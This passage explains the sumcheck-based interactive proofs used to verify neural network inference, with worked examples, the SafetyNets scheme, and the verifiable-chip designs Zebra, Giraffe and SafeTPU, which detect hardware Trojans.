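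A sum over a single variable shows how a round works:

$$\sum_{j\in\{0,1\}}(1+j)(5+2j)=1\cdot5+2\cdot7=19$$

This is the top-left entry of the product Z = WY above, because 1 + j gives the first row of W, (1, 2), and 5 + 2j gives the first column of Y, (5, 7). An honest prover multiplies out the brackets and sends the polynomial 5 + 7j + 2j². The verifier adds its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 14, and gets 19 as claimed. The verifier then picks a random field element, say 3, and checks that the polynomial and the original expression have the same value there, which is 44.

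Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 20. The correct polynomial would fail the check, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 19. So the prover sends a different one, such as 6 + 6j + 2j², whose values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 14 and add up to 20. At the random point 3, however, this polynomial gives 42, while (1 + 3)(5 + 6) is 44, so the verifier rejects. The two polynomials differ by 1 − j, so they agree only at j = 1, and the verifier misses this false claim with probability 1/p. Another false polynomial could agree with the correct one at two points but no more, because both have degree 2. The soundness error is therefore at most 2/p.

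The protocol saves the verifier work when there are many variables. With only one, the verifier could more easily add the two terms itself. In round 1, the prover leaves x₁ open, sums g over all values of the other variables, and sends the resulting polynomial in x₁. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to H, then replaces x₁ with a random number r₁. The polynomial's value at r₁ is now the claimed value of a sum with half as many terms, and round 2 treats x₂ in the same way. After the last round, no sum is left, and the verifier only has to evaluate g at the point whose coordinates are the random numbers.

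Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, works through an example with g = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, whose eight values add up to 12:

| Round | Prover's polynomial | Verifier's check | Random point | Claim for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8x₁³ + 2x₁ + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 2 | 69 |
| 2 | 34 + x₂ | 34 + 35 = 69 | 3 | 37 |
| 3 | 16 + 5x₃ | 16 + 21 = 37 | 6 | 46 |

The verifier finishes by computing g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18, which is 46.

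A prover who starts from a false total has to send a wrong polynomial in round 1. If g has degree at most d in each variable, the wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at no more than d points. So with probability at least 1 − d/p, the claim for round 2 is also false, and the prover has to send a wrong polynomial again. If the claim is still false after the last round, the verifier notices when it evaluates g. Over v rounds, the prover's chance of going undetected is at most vd/p. For 30 variables, degree 2 and a 61-bit prime, that is about 1 in 38 quadrillion.

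This bound holds however much computing power the prover has. As in Freivalds' test, the order matters, so the prover must send each polynomial before learning that round's random number.

### Multilinear extensions

The layers of a network produce tables of numbers, and the sumcheck protocol needs polynomials. The multilinear extension converts one into the other. To construct it, number the rows and columns of the table in binary and treat each binary digit as a variable. Exactly one polynomial has degree at most one in each variable and agrees with the table at all its 0/1 points. For the matrix W above, with t for the row and u for the column, it is

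$$W(t,u)=1(1-t)(1-u)+2(1-t)u+3t(1-u)+4tu=1+2t+u$$

Setting t and u to 0 or 1 gives back the four entries, but t and u can also be any other elements of the field. For example, W(2, 4) = 9. A matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has an extension with 22 variables, 11 for the row and 11 for the column. If a table's size isn't a power of two, it can be padded with zeros to the next power of two.

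The extension is useful because even a small change to a table changes its extension at almost every point. If someone changes the 4 in W to a 5, the extension gains the term tu, so its value changes wherever neither t nor u is zero. More generally, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma implies that the v-variable extensions of two different tables agree on at most a fraction v/p of all points. A verifier can therefore compare two tables of four million numbers by comparing their extensions at one random point, with an error probability of at most 22/p.

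That random value is a weighted sum of all the entries in the table. The weights serve the same purpose as the random vector in Freivalds' test, except that the verifier builds them all from 22 random numbers. Computing the sum takes time proportional to the size of the table.

### From a circuit's output back to its input

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017, the full version of work first presented in 2008) combines these two tools to prove the result of any arithmetic circuit. The circuit consists of layers, and each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer before it. Many earlier interactive proofs assumed an honest prover that could do computations far beyond any real computer. In this one, an honest prover needs only ordinary computing power, and the proof remains sound even against a dishonest prover with unlimited power.

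Number the layers from the output, so that layer 0 holds the outputs, and let V_i be the extension of the table of gate values in layer i. In a simplified form that Thaler gives, the key equation is

$$V_i(z)=\sum_{b,c}\Big[\mathrm{add}_i(z,b,c)\big(V_{i+1}(b)+V_{i+1}(c)\big)+\mathrm{mult}_i(z,b,c)\,V_{i+1}(b)\,V_{i+1}(c)\Big]$$

Here b and c run over all the gates of layer i + 1. The function add_i is the extension of a table that holds 1 where gate z adds the outputs of gates b and c, and 0 everywhere else. The function mult_i is defined the same way for multiplication. When z is the number of an actual gate, every term but one is zero, and the equation reduces to that gate's sum or product.

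The prover starts by sending the outputs. The verifier picks a random point z, evaluates the extension of these claimed outputs there, and asks the prover to prove that the circuit gives this value of V₀(z). The equation writes V₀(z) as a sum, so they run the sumcheck protocol on it. At the end, the verifier needs the values of V₁ at two random points, which it can't compute without running the circuit. The prover supplies these two values and proves them in terms of layer 2, and the process repeats for each layer. After the last layer, the remaining claim is about the circuit's input, which the verifier has and can check.

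The number of claims would double at every layer if nothing were done to combine them. To prevent this, the verifier draws a line through the two random points, and the prover sends a polynomial that gives the extension's values along this line. The verifier then picks one random point on the line and carries forward only the claim about the extension's value there.

The verifier never sees the values inside the circuit. With later improvements, the messages for a circuit of S gates and d layers amount to roughly d log S numbers plus the outputs. The verifier's work is about the same, plus one pass over the inputs. The verifier also has to evaluate add_i and mult_i, which takes little work only if the wiring follows a regular pattern, as it does in most neural networks.

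The prover's work was the main obstacle to using the protocol. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced it to about S log S steps. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) reduced it further, to a constant multiple of S, for circuits with regular wiring. In tests, that prover took less than ten times as long as a program that only evaluated the circuit. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) applies the layered proof to transformers, and the Zebra chip runs a version of it in hardware.

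### Thaler's protocol for matrix products

Writing the product of two n-by-n matrices as a circuit is wasteful, because the circuit needs n³ multiplication gates. The 2013 paper also contains a special protocol that lets the prover work with the n² entries instead. It rests on the equation

$$Z(q,r)=\sum_{j}W(q,j)\,Y(j,r)$$

where j runs over the columns of W, numbered in binary. If q and r stand for an actual row and column, this is the definition of a matrix product. Both sides have degree at most one in every variable of q and r, and a table has only one such extension, so the equation holds at all other points too.

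In the running example, Z(q, r) is 19 + 24q + 3r + 4qr. If the verifier picks q = 2 and r = 3, the extension equals 100. The sum on the right is 5 · 8 + 6 · 10, which is also 100. For the sumcheck, the prover sends (5 + j)(8 + 2j) = 40 + 18j + 2j². If the verifier's next random number is 4, the polynomial equals 144, which should match W(2, 4) · Y(4, 3) = 9 · 16. The false product Z′, which passed every fixed checksum, gives 115 at (2, 3) instead of 100, so a prover who sent it would have to prove a false sum.

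The sumcheck turns a claim about Z into claims about one value of W and one value of Y. If Y was the result of an earlier step, the next part of the proof can prove the claim about Y, so the prover never has to send Y. This is the main advantage over Freivalds' test. Thaler gives the example of finding the diameter of a graph (the largest distance in steps between any two nodes) by repeated matrix multiplication. For a graph with a million nodes, sending one full matrix takes terabytes, while the proof takes kilobytes.

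The prover can compute the product by any method and then does only about n² extra steps. For n = 2,048, multiplying the matrices in a field with a 61-bit prime took 73.65 seconds on one processor, and preparing the proof took another 0.13 seconds. The verifier needed 2.89 seconds. Multiplying the same matrices with ordinary 64-bit integers took 18.23 seconds, so the field arithmetic required for the proof made the multiplication four times slower.

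### How SafetyNets proves a network

SafetyNets alternates Thaler's matrix protocol with a second sumcheck for the non-linear steps. Its largest test network, which recognises speech sounds, takes 1,845 numbers describing a short piece of audio, passes them through three hidden layers of 2,000 units each, and returns scores for 183 classes. The server processes a batch of inputs together, so the values at each layer form a matrix with one column per input.

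After each matrix product, a network applies a non-linear activation function to every number, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU doesn't work here because the sumcheck protocol needs polynomials of low degree. In a field of p elements, half of which represent negative numbers, ReLU is zero on about p/2 elements, and a nonzero polynomial with that many zeros has a degree of at least p/2. The prover would have to send about that many numbers in each round. SafetyNets therefore uses squaring, which has degree 2.

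Squaring needs its own sumcheck, because the extension of a table of squares is not the square of the table's extension. For example, the table (2, 3) has the extension 2 + t, and the table of squares (4, 9) has the extension 4 + 5t. At t = 2, the first gives 4, whose square is 16, but the second gives 14. The correct relation between the inputs Z and the outputs Y of a squaring step is a sum over all positions in the table:

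$$Y(s,r)=\sum_{j,k}I(s,j)\,I(r,k)\,Z(j,k)^2$$

I is the extension of the identity matrix, which holds 1 where the row and column indices are equal and 0 elsewhere. In the small example, the sum at t = 2 is −1 · 4 + 2 · 9 = 14, as it should be.

For the speech network, let W₁ to W₄ be the weight matrices, Z₁ to Z₄ the results of the matrix products, and Y₁ to Y₃ the squared values. Leaving out the constants that each layer adds, the proof goes as follows:

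1. The server runs the network and sends Z₄, the scores for the whole batch. The client applies softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, on its own machine.
2. The client picks a random point (q, r) and computes Z₄(q, r) from the scores it received.
3. The matrix sumcheck reduces this value to W₄(q, s) and Y₃(s, r), where s consists of the client's random numbers. The client computes W₄(q, s) from its own copy of the weights.
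4. The sumcheck for squares turns the claim about Y₃ into a claim about Z₃ at a new random point.
5. The client and server repeat steps 3 and 4 for the earlier layers until only a claim about the input is left. The client checks it against the batch that it sent.

If any check fails, the client rejects the whole batch. Each step leaves only one claim that the client can't check directly, so the line trick from the general protocol isn't needed here. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, can be written as matrices that are mostly zeros, so the scheme works for them too.

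Ghodsi and colleagues bound the soundness error by

$$\epsilon=\frac{3b\sum_i n_i}{p}$$

where b is the batch size and n_i is the width of layer i, including the input. The widths of the speech network add up to 1,845 + 3 · 2,000 + 183 = 8,028. For a batch of 2,048, the numerator is about 49 million. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, a wrong result then gets through at most once in 47 billion tries, and with 2¹²⁷ − 1, the prime used for the speech test, at most once in about 3 × 10³⁰.

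Even these figures are too pessimistic. For instance, the bound adds b · 183/p, or about 375,000/p, for checking the scores at one random point instead of all of them. But by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, that step adds at most 19/p, because the table of scores has 19 variables. Summing the degrees over all the rounds of the proof gives an overall bound of a few hundred divided by p.

### Turning a trained network into whole numbers

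After ordinary floating-point training, SafetyNets quantizes the network by multiplying the inputs by a factor α and the weights by a factor β, then rounding. Larger factors preserve more precision. But the field can only represent numbers between about −p/2 and p/2, and SafetyNets does not scale the numbers back down between layers, because division and rounding are not low-degree polynomials.

The numbers therefore grow quickly. After the first matrix product, every value is αβ times its true size. Squaring makes this α²β², and the next product makes it α²β³. The networks for images have two squaring steps and three weight layers, so their scores are α⁴β⁷ times too large. Doubling α should multiply the largest value by 16, and doubling β should multiply it by 128. The measured values grow by about these ratios, but the paper's table attributes the larger ratio to α and the smaller one to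 β.

On a set of handwritten digits with random backgrounds, setting both factors to 4 gave a validation error of 18.8%, and setting both to 16 gave 3.6%. With both at 16, the largest number in the network was 1.3 × 10¹⁵, well below the limit of about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ for the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. Setting both to 64 would have raised the largest number to 5.6 × 10²¹, far above the limit, without reducing the error further.

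A larger prime allows larger numbers but slows down every addition and multiplication. Ghodsi and colleagues considered only 2⁶¹ − 1 and 2¹²⁷ − 1, because reducing a number modulo a prime of this form takes very little computation. For instance, shifting the bits above the 61st down by 61 places and adding them to the lowest 61 bits doesn't change the number's remainder modulo 2⁶¹ − 1.

The factors are chosen on validation data, so an unusual input could still produce numbers outside the permitted range, which would wrap around and give a meaningless answer. The proof would still be valid, because the server would have done the field arithmetic correctly. To rule out overflow, the client would need a limit on the size of its inputs and a proof that no input within that limit can cause it.

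### Test results

| Task | Network | Prime | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | two convolutional layers and an output layer | 2¹²⁷ − 1 | 0.63% |
| MNIST-Back-Rand (digits on random backgrounds) | same design | 2⁶¹ − 1 | 4.67% |
| TIMIT (speech sounds) | three hidden layers and an output layer | 2¹²⁷ − 1 | 25.7% |

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 75.22% for TIMIT, or an error of 24.8%, so the two figures don't quite agree. In either case, networks with squares performed about as well as the same networks with ReLU, and they seemed to learn faster. Training them required capping the size of each update, because squaring can make the updates very large. Other work had already achieved better results, with an error of 0.45% on MNIST from a method that SafetyNets can't support and 18.5% on TIMIT from an ensemble of nine networks. SafetyNets might have been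 able to prove those nine networks one at a time and leave the averaging to the client.

Ghodsi and colleagues tested SafetyNets on the speech network, using a laptop processor and batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs. For the client, checking a batch was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network on it. Producing the proof added about 5% to the server's time. For a batch of 2,048, the client and server exchanged less than 8 KB in addition to the inputs and outputs.

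The last figure agrees with the paper's formulas, which give about 500 field elements of 16 bytes each. Without the sumcheck for squares, the server would have to send the results of the three hidden layers, about 12 million numbers or 200 MB. In exchange for the reduced traffic, the proof adds waiting time, because it takes about 110 rounds and the server must receive the client's random number before it can continue. If each round trip took 50 milliseconds, the exchange would take more than five seconds.

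The 5% figure understates the slowdown from proving, because the baseline is a server that runs the same network in field arithmetic, which it would do only to produce a proof. Thaler's timings suggest that switching from ordinary integers to field arithmetic makes matrix products about four times slower with the 61-bit prime, and the 127-bit prime used for the speech network is presumably slower still. A GPU running the original floating-point network would be much faster than a server using either prime.

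The speech network is also a favourable case because its layers are wide, and in a wide layer the matrix product takes far more work than the proof. For one hidden layer and a batch of 2,048, the product takes about 8 billion multiplications, while the extra work for the proof grows with the sizes of the tables, which have about 4 million entries each. Convolutional layers do less arithmetic for each number they produce, so the proof would probably increase the server's time by a larger proportion. The published server times don't include the convolutional networks.

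### Batches and weights

The client must store all the weights and go through them for every proof, because each proof evaluates their extensions at new random points. The speech network has about 12 million weights, so this takes at least 12 million multiplications, about as many as running the network on a single input. A client with only one input would therefore do better to run the network itself.

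The client saves work only when it batches inputs, because one pass over the weights then covers the whole batch. This explains why the advantage grew about tenfold when the batch grew eightfold. If the trend also holds for smaller batches, the client would break even at around 30 inputs. That may suit a company that classifies a large archive of recordings, but not a person who sends one recording and waits for the answer. Slalom's precomputed checks avoid this problem but require far more traffic.

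Goldwasser and colleagues had already noted in *Delegating Computation* that if the verifier can obtain values of its input's extension without computing them, the rest of its work no longer grows with the length of the input. In a neural network, the weights are by far the longest input. Later systems have the server commit to the weights and then prove each value of their extension that the verifier needs. *Sable* (2026), a sumcheck-based system for language models, uses such a commitment, so a client can check its proofs without having the weights.

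### Which networks qualify

A provider can't take an existing model and prove it with SafetyNets. The method excludes ReLU and max pooling, a common step that keeps the largest number in each small region of an image. It allows softmax only at the end, where the client can compute it, which rules out transformers because they apply softmax in every attention layer. So the provider has to train a new network that uses squares in place of ReLU and adds up the numbers in each region in place of max pooling. This worked in tests on networks with three or four layers of weights, but the tests don't show that it works for large models.

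Depth is a serious obstacle even if training succeeds, because each squaring step doubles the number of digits. With both factors at 16, the speech network's scores are scaled up by a factor of 2⁹², which is already too large for the smaller prime. In a network with ten layers of weights, the factor would exceed 2⁶¹⁰⁰, and every addition and multiplication would involve numbers of over 6,000 bits. Practical proofs of deep networks need a way to round numbers between layers. Lookup arguments later provided one, along with a way to prove ReLU.

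### Privacy and other verifiers

SafetyNets provides no privacy, since the client knows the weights and the server sees the inputs. CryptoNets, a system from 2016, encrypts the client's inputs to hide them from the server but gives no evidence that the answers are correct. Ghodsi and colleagues estimate that a client of CryptoNets would spend about 600 seconds on a batch of 4,096 handwritten digits, compared with less than 10 seconds for a client of SafetyNets. They conclude that integrity is probably easier to achieve in practice than privacy.

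A provider can't keep its weights secret just by withholding them from the client, because the polynomials that the server sends in each round are partial sums computed from the weights and the data. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) points out that the ordinary sumcheck protocol therefore reveals the results of intermediate computations. A provider that wants zero knowledge also has to hide these polynomials, for example by masking them with random ones.

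The proof also convinces only the client that took part in it. A record of the exchange would not persuade a court or a regulator, because the client and the server could have agreed on the "random" numbers beforehand. Thaler describes the standard remedy, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which the prover derives each challenge by applying a cryptographic hash function to its earlier messages. Anyone can then check the proof without interacting with the prover. But the guarantee no longer covers provers with unlimited computing power, because such a prover could keep trying different messages until the hash function produced a challenge that let a false claim through.

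## Chips that prove their own results: Zebra, Giraffe and SafeTPU

SafetyNets runs in software on an ordinary processor, which does field arithmetic slowly. A custom chip can do it faster with dedicated circuits. The layered proof is therefore a possible solution to the foundry problem, in which a designer buys a fast chip from an untrusted factory and checks its results with a slower chip from a trusted one. Wahby and colleagues call the fast chip a verifiable ASIC because it delivers a proof with each result. Their design, Zebra, was the first hardware implementation of this kind of proof system. Giraffe followed in 2017, and SafeTPU applied the idea to neural networks in 2020.

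A client who rents a server can usually ignore how much work the server does to produce a proof, but the designer of a verifiable ASIC pays for both the prover chip and the verifier chip. Zebra therefore has to pass a stricter test, in which the prover, the verifier and the traffic between them must together use fewer resources than one trusted chip that does the whole computation. Wahby and colleagues measure these resources in two ways, as energy per run and as chip area divided by throughput. Earlier proof systems were far from passing this test, because their provers did at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself, and usually more than ten million times as much.

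### Why old technology leaves room for a proof

Engineers name a manufacturing process after the size of its smallest transistors. As a rule of thumb, the area of a circuit shrinks with the square of that size, and the energy per operation with the cube. To quantify this, Wahby and colleagues designed adders and multipliers for the field with p = 2⁶¹ − 1. They then used synthesis software, which turns a circuit description into logic gates, to target a mid-1990s process (350 nm) and a much newer one (45 nm).

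| | 350 nm | 45 nm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per multiplication | 220 nJ | 0.21 nJ | about 1,050 |
| Energy per addition | 3.1 nJ | 0.006 nJ | about 520 |
| Area of a multiplier | 2.7 mm² | 0.069 mm² | 39 |
| Time per multiplication | 26 ns | 2.3 ns | 11 |

So the newer chip can do about a thousand multiplications for the energy the old chip uses for one. The prover can therefore do a lot of extra work and still save energy overall, as long as the proof takes enough work off the old chip.

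Zebra's published cost formulas show how close the contest is. Take a circuit with 20 layers of 16,384 gates, half of them multiplications, which is the standard case in the evaluation. The formulas, which leave out minor terms, give roughly these figures:

| | Field multiplications | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted 350 nm chip doing everything | 164,000 | 37 mJ |
| Verifier at 350 nm | 100,000 | 22 mJ |
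| Prover at 45 nm | 73 million | 16 mJ |

The prover does about 450 times as many multiplications as the computation needs. With a 45 nm prover, the two chips together use 38 mJ, slightly more than the trusted chip would use alone. Zebra's main results instead assume a 7 nm prover, which uses a small part of the total energy, and the two chips then use a little over 60% of what the trusted chip would use alone.

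The verifier's savings are limited because it has to process the inputs and outputs, which takes three multiplications for every number in them. That accounts for 98% of its multiplications here. A layer in the middle of the circuit takes only about 98 multiplications to check, although it contains 16,384 gates. Doubling the number of layers would therefore double the trusted chip's work but add only about 2% to the verifier's multiplications. This kind of verifier saves very little when the computation is shallow and has a lot of data.

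### Inside Zebra's prover

Wahby and colleagues first spent several months trying to build hardware for another family of proofs, the one behind the software system Pinocchio. These proofs need only one message and apply to more kinds of program. But their provers work on the entire computation at once, using polynomials whose degree grows with the total number of gates, and they mix Fourier transforms with cryptographic operations. The team couldn't design a practical chip for them. The layered proof, by contrast, uses almost only field additions and multiplications, and the work for each layer depends only on the layers next to it.

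In Zebra, each layer of the circuit has a sub-prover, which computes the values of the layer's gates and passes them to the next layer. The proof runs in the opposite direction, from output to input, so each sub-prover has to store its values until the proof reaches its layer. If the chip has room for a physical sub-prover per layer, they can work like an assembly line, with each proving its own layer for a different run. A chip with 20 of them completes proofs 20 times as often as a chip that uses one sub-prover for all 20 layers in turn.

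Inside a sub-prover, every gate has its own small unit. In each round of the sumcheck protocol, the prover must send a polynomial of degree 2, given by its values at 0, 1 and 2. The units compute their gates' contributions to all three values at the same time, and a tree of adders sums them. To save area, the same tree later adds up the values that the prover sends to merge two claims into one, which is possible because the two jobs never coincide. Zebra also keeps each value in a register close to the unit that needs it, because the units would have to queue for a central memory.

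Zebra's prover does extra multiplications to avoid waiting for the verifier. To merge two claims, the prover evaluates a layer's extension at several points along a line, and the verifier reveals the coordinates that define the line one at a time. Zebra updates its partial products as each coordinate arrives, rather than waiting for the last one. In the example above, these updates account for most of the 73 million multiplications.

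For the same example, the two chips exchange messages about 580 times per run. Sending them over an ordinary circuit board would be slow and use a lot of energy, so Zebra relies on 3D packaging, which stacks the chips.

The soundness error is at most 1,414 divided by 2⁶¹, or about one in 1.6 quadrillion. A prover that cheated 10,000 times a second would need roughly 5,000 years to expect one success.

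### Challenges on a hard drive

The figures above exclude the work of evaluating the extensions of the wiring tables, add_i and mult_i, at random points for every layer. Even with the best method available to Zebra, this takes 12 to 15 operations per gate, while running the circuit takes one. A verifier that did this work itself for a single run would therefore do more work than if it had just run the circuit.

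The values depend on the circuit and on the random challenges, but not on the input, so someone else can prepare them. In Zebra, the trusted integrator who assembles the two chips also picks the challenges, computes the values and delivers them on a hard drive. At 10,000 runs a second and 10,000 bytes per run, the operator uses up a 10-terabyte drive in about a day. Anyone can make the drive, because the integrator encrypts the data and the verifier rejects any run whose data have been tampered with.

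This moves the work without reducing it. To make the preparation practical, the integrator sends the same challenges to all the verifiers in use. With a few thousand verifiers, each one's share of the work becomes negligible.

The drive's one real benefit is that a single trusted chip design can check many different computations, because the verifier gets almost all its information about the circuit from the prepared values. A trusted chip that did the work directly would need a new design for each computation, and carefully verified designs are expensive.

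### Zebra's results

Wahby and colleagues compared Zebra with a trusted 350 nm chip on two tasks, neither of them a neural network. They limited each chip to 200 mm² and the total power to 150 watts.

The first task was the number-theoretic transform, a version of the fast Fourier transform in a finite field. Zebra roughly matched the baseline on transforms of 1,024 points and did two to three times better on larger ones, with a smaller advantage in area than in energy. At 8,192 points, the verifier used 17,000 µJ for computation and the prover 150 µJ. The prover also filled about 197 of the permitted 200 mm², leaving no room for much larger transforms.

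The second task was point multiplication on Curve25519, an elliptic curve that many encrypted connections use. It is a chain of 255 steps, each only about eight gates wide, which is the worst shape for Zebra. So the designers cut the chain into 51 runs of five steps and processed many chains in parallel. With several hundred chains, Zebra did about twice as well as the trusted chip. All the chains processed together had to use the same secret number, which suits some web servers but not every application.

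Zebra generally came out ahead only if more than a decade of technology separated the two factories, and the computation had tens of thousands of operations and was naturally expressed in field arithmetic. Comparisons, bit operations and ordinary fixed-width integers need much larger circuits in a field, while a normal chip handles them very efficiently. A designer who trusts a modern processor is probably best off running the computation on it.

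The results come from synthesis, simulation and the cost model, not from manufactured chips. The figures for communication and storage come from published chips. The designers checked the model's predictions for the prover on layers of up to 128 gates, where it overestimated the area by 8% to 11% and predicted the delay to within 1%. They simulated transforms of up to 64 points. Results for anything larger, or for 7 nm, are extrapolations.

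This has little effect on the energy results, because the verifier uses nearly all of the energy and its arithmetic figures come directly from synthesis at 350 nm. If the prover needed ten times the predicted energy on the 8,192-point transform, the total would rise by only about 12%. The area results are less certain, because they depend on how much circuitry fits on the advanced chip.

Even where Zebra uses less energy than a chip from the old factory, it uses far more than an unchecked 45 nm chip would. In the 20-layer example, the unchecked chip would use about 0.035 mJ, roughly a thousandth of what Zebra's prover and verifier use together. Zebra therefore makes sense for someone whose only alternative is a chip from the old factory.

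### Giraffe pays for its own preparation

Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017), in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, called the daily drive a "preposterous assumption" and designed Giraffe to work without it. Giraffe's verifier evaluates the wiring during each run, and the cost test includes that work.

To make this practical, Giraffe runs many copies of the same circuit on different inputs and proves them together. The copies have the same wiring, so the verifier evaluates it once for all of them. Zebra's figure of 12 to 15 operations per gate suggests how many copies this takes. If half the gates multiply and the work of addition is negligible, a trusted chip does half a multiplication per gate for each copy, so running 24 to 30 copies would take it as much work as the wiring takes the verifier. Giraffe's simulations put the break-even point for energy at about 30 copies. The size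 of each copy hardly matters, because a larger circuit increases both the work of evaluating the wiring and the savings. The break-even point ranged from about 40 copies for layers of 8 gates to about 20 for layers of more than 1,024.

Giraffe also changes the order of the sumcheck. The sum for each layer runs over the copies and over the gates within a copy. An earlier protocol by Thaler dealt with the gates first, so in every one of those rounds the prover had to go through all the copies. Giraffe deals with the copies first. With N copies of a layer of G gates, the first round leaves half the copies, the next a quarter, and so on, so these rounds take about

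$$\frac{NG}{2}+\frac{NG}{4}+\cdots+G\approx NG$$

steps in total. After them, the remaining rounds have only the equivalent of one copy to work on. The prover's total work for d layers drops from about dNG log G to d(NG + G log G). With many copies, that is about ten times the work of running the circuits, however wide they are.

The third improvement reduces the largest part of the verifier's work, the three multiplications for each input and output. An extension's value is a weighted sum of the numbers in a table, and the weights follow a repeating pattern. For a table of 262,144 numbers, Giraffe computes 512 weights once, uses them to condense each block of 512 numbers into one, and then combines the 512 results. This takes about 264,000 multiplications, or just over one per number, compared with about 786,000 for Zebra's method.

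Zebra needed separate hardware for every gate in a layer, which limited the size of the computation. Giraffe reuses its hardware within a layer, and its design software automatically adds parallel units if the chip has space. On the elliptic-curve task, this allowed computations about 500 times larger on the same chip area. Giraffe needed about 600 parallel operations to break even, compared with 100 for Zebra, but Zebra's figure leaves out the work of producing the drive's contents.

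Programs rarely consist entirely of field arithmetic, so Giraffe's compiler picks out the parts worth sending to the prover and leaves the rest to the trusted side. One test program searched for a pattern in a coarse version of an image, then examined the matching region in a finer version. The prover did the matching, but the trusted side selected the region because that step is awkward in an arithmetic circuit. Giraffe saved energy above about 30 parallel searches, and as the number grew, its energy use fell to a fifth of what the trusted chip would have used.

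Across its tests, Giraffe used about three to five times less energy than the trusted chip, but this result also comes from simulation and modelling. Giraffe still needs a large technology gap, and it did less well on chip area than on energy, so a system that saves electricity could cost more to manufacture.

The need for many copies of the same computation restricts neural networks less than most programs, because a batch of photographs going through one classifier is already the same computation on different inputs. SafetyNets also depends on batches.

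### SafeTPU

Siddharth Garg, who worked on both Zebra and SafetyNets, later combined the two lines of research. NYU's *Hardware Security* page lists verifiable hardware for matrix multiplication and for neural networks among the results. *Do Not Trust, Verify* (Mera Collantes and Garg, 2020) presented the accelerator for matrix multiplication, and *SafeTPU* (Mera Collantes, Ghodsi and Garg, 2020) presented the one for neural networks.

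SafeTPU is meant to detect wrong results caused by hardware Trojans or by faults that an attacker induces in the running chip. A proof covers both because it concerns only the result. Many other defences look for a particular sign of tampering, such as unusual power consumption or extra transistors visible under a microscope. Wahby and colleagues cite a Trojan that would escape the microscope because it changes only the chemical treatment of a few transistors. NYU describes the aim of a verifiable ASIC as detecting "any Trojan that modifies the IC's [chip's] input/output functionality".

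The Trojan of Warnecke and colleagues swaps weights inside the accelerator and leaves the model file intact. If the swap changes an output, the proof will almost certainly fail a SafetyNets client's check, because the client evaluates the weights' extension from its own copy, and the extension of the altered weights has a different value at nearly every random point.

SafeTPU saves hardware mainly by using the accelerator's own multipliers to produce the proof. In Zebra's figures for 45 nm, a field multiplier takes up more than ten times the area of a field adder, so a second set of multipliers just for proofs would probably be the largest addition to the chip. The second set would also be idle much of the time on a network with wide layers, where the proof is a small part of the work.

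SafeTPU also changes the proof protocol to save time and memory. A chip that proves a network backwards from its output must either store each layer's results until the proof reaches that layer or compute them again. An accelerator that only runs the network can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them.

Mera Collantes, Ghodsi and Garg built a prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The proof machinery took 28% extra area, and the design was 3.15 times as fast as the earlier state of the art. Both figures are encouraging, but they aren't enough to determine whether the arrangement is worthwhile. The speedup is relative to earlier work, so it doesn't show how much slower the design is than an unprotected accelerator. Zebra's test also requires measuring the resources used by the verifier and those needed to run the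 same network entirely on trusted technology.

The area overhead of a chip like this also depends heavily on the accelerator it is based on. The same multipliers can serve both the computation and the proof only if they already work in the proof's field. Ordinary AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers, and a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of its width, so a 61-bit multiplier takes up about as much space as 58 8-bit multipliers. Adding proofs to an 8-bit accelerator would therefore mean giving up most of its multipliers or making the chip much larger, while an accelerator that already does wide field arithmetic needs only a modest extension. Zebra and Giraffe avoid this problem by assuming that the computation is already in a field, which is hard to defend for neural networks.

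After Zebra, Garg said in I-Connect007's *Cybersecurity Researchers Design a Chip that Checks for Sabotage* that the team planned to prototype its ideas "with real silicon chips" and to reduce the traffic between prover and verifier. Ten years after Zebra, no one seems to have manufactured such a pair of chips, for neural networks or anything else. Much of the later hardware research on proofs is about speeding up cryptographic provers, which don't need a trusted chip beside them.

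### What the operator has to trust

The soundness bound covers only the messages between prover and verifier. The operator of a verifiable ASIC also relies on several properties of the physical system, which Wahby and colleagues list as assumptions.

One difficulty is isolating the prover. Without isolation, the prover could disrupt the verifier, read the verifier's secrets or pass on what it has learned. Electromagnetic shielding would help, but isolation conflicts with Zebra's need for fast communication, because stacking the two chips in one package puts the untrusted prover right next to the verifier it must not observe. Isolation would be harder still for chips that run large AI models, which constantly exchange data with many other accelerators.

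The operator also has to trust that the verifier does what its designer specified. This seems reasonable for a simple chip from a domestic factory, or for a processor made before people worried about Trojans. But Zebra's verifier is large. In the three elliptic-curve designs it took up about 175 to 200 mm², close to the maximum, and it was smaller than the prover only in the largest design. It needs trusted designers and production masks as well as a trusted factory. A flaw in it could make the proofs worthless, though one well-tested design can be used for many computations.

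*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is meant to make the trusted part much simpler. Fast hardware reruns computations, while the security-critical devices do only basic jobs, such as hashing and comparing data and controlling what information gets through. Zero-knowledge proofs are a tentative second choice in the plan, "if and when they mature".

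The integrator joins the right verifier to the prover. In Zebra, the integrator also chooses the challenges and shares an encryption key with each verifier. A dishonest employee or a thief who obtained that key could read the challenges for every run on the drive. Giraffe removes this weakness because its verifier does its own preparation, but it still needs a trustworthy integrator to assemble the system.

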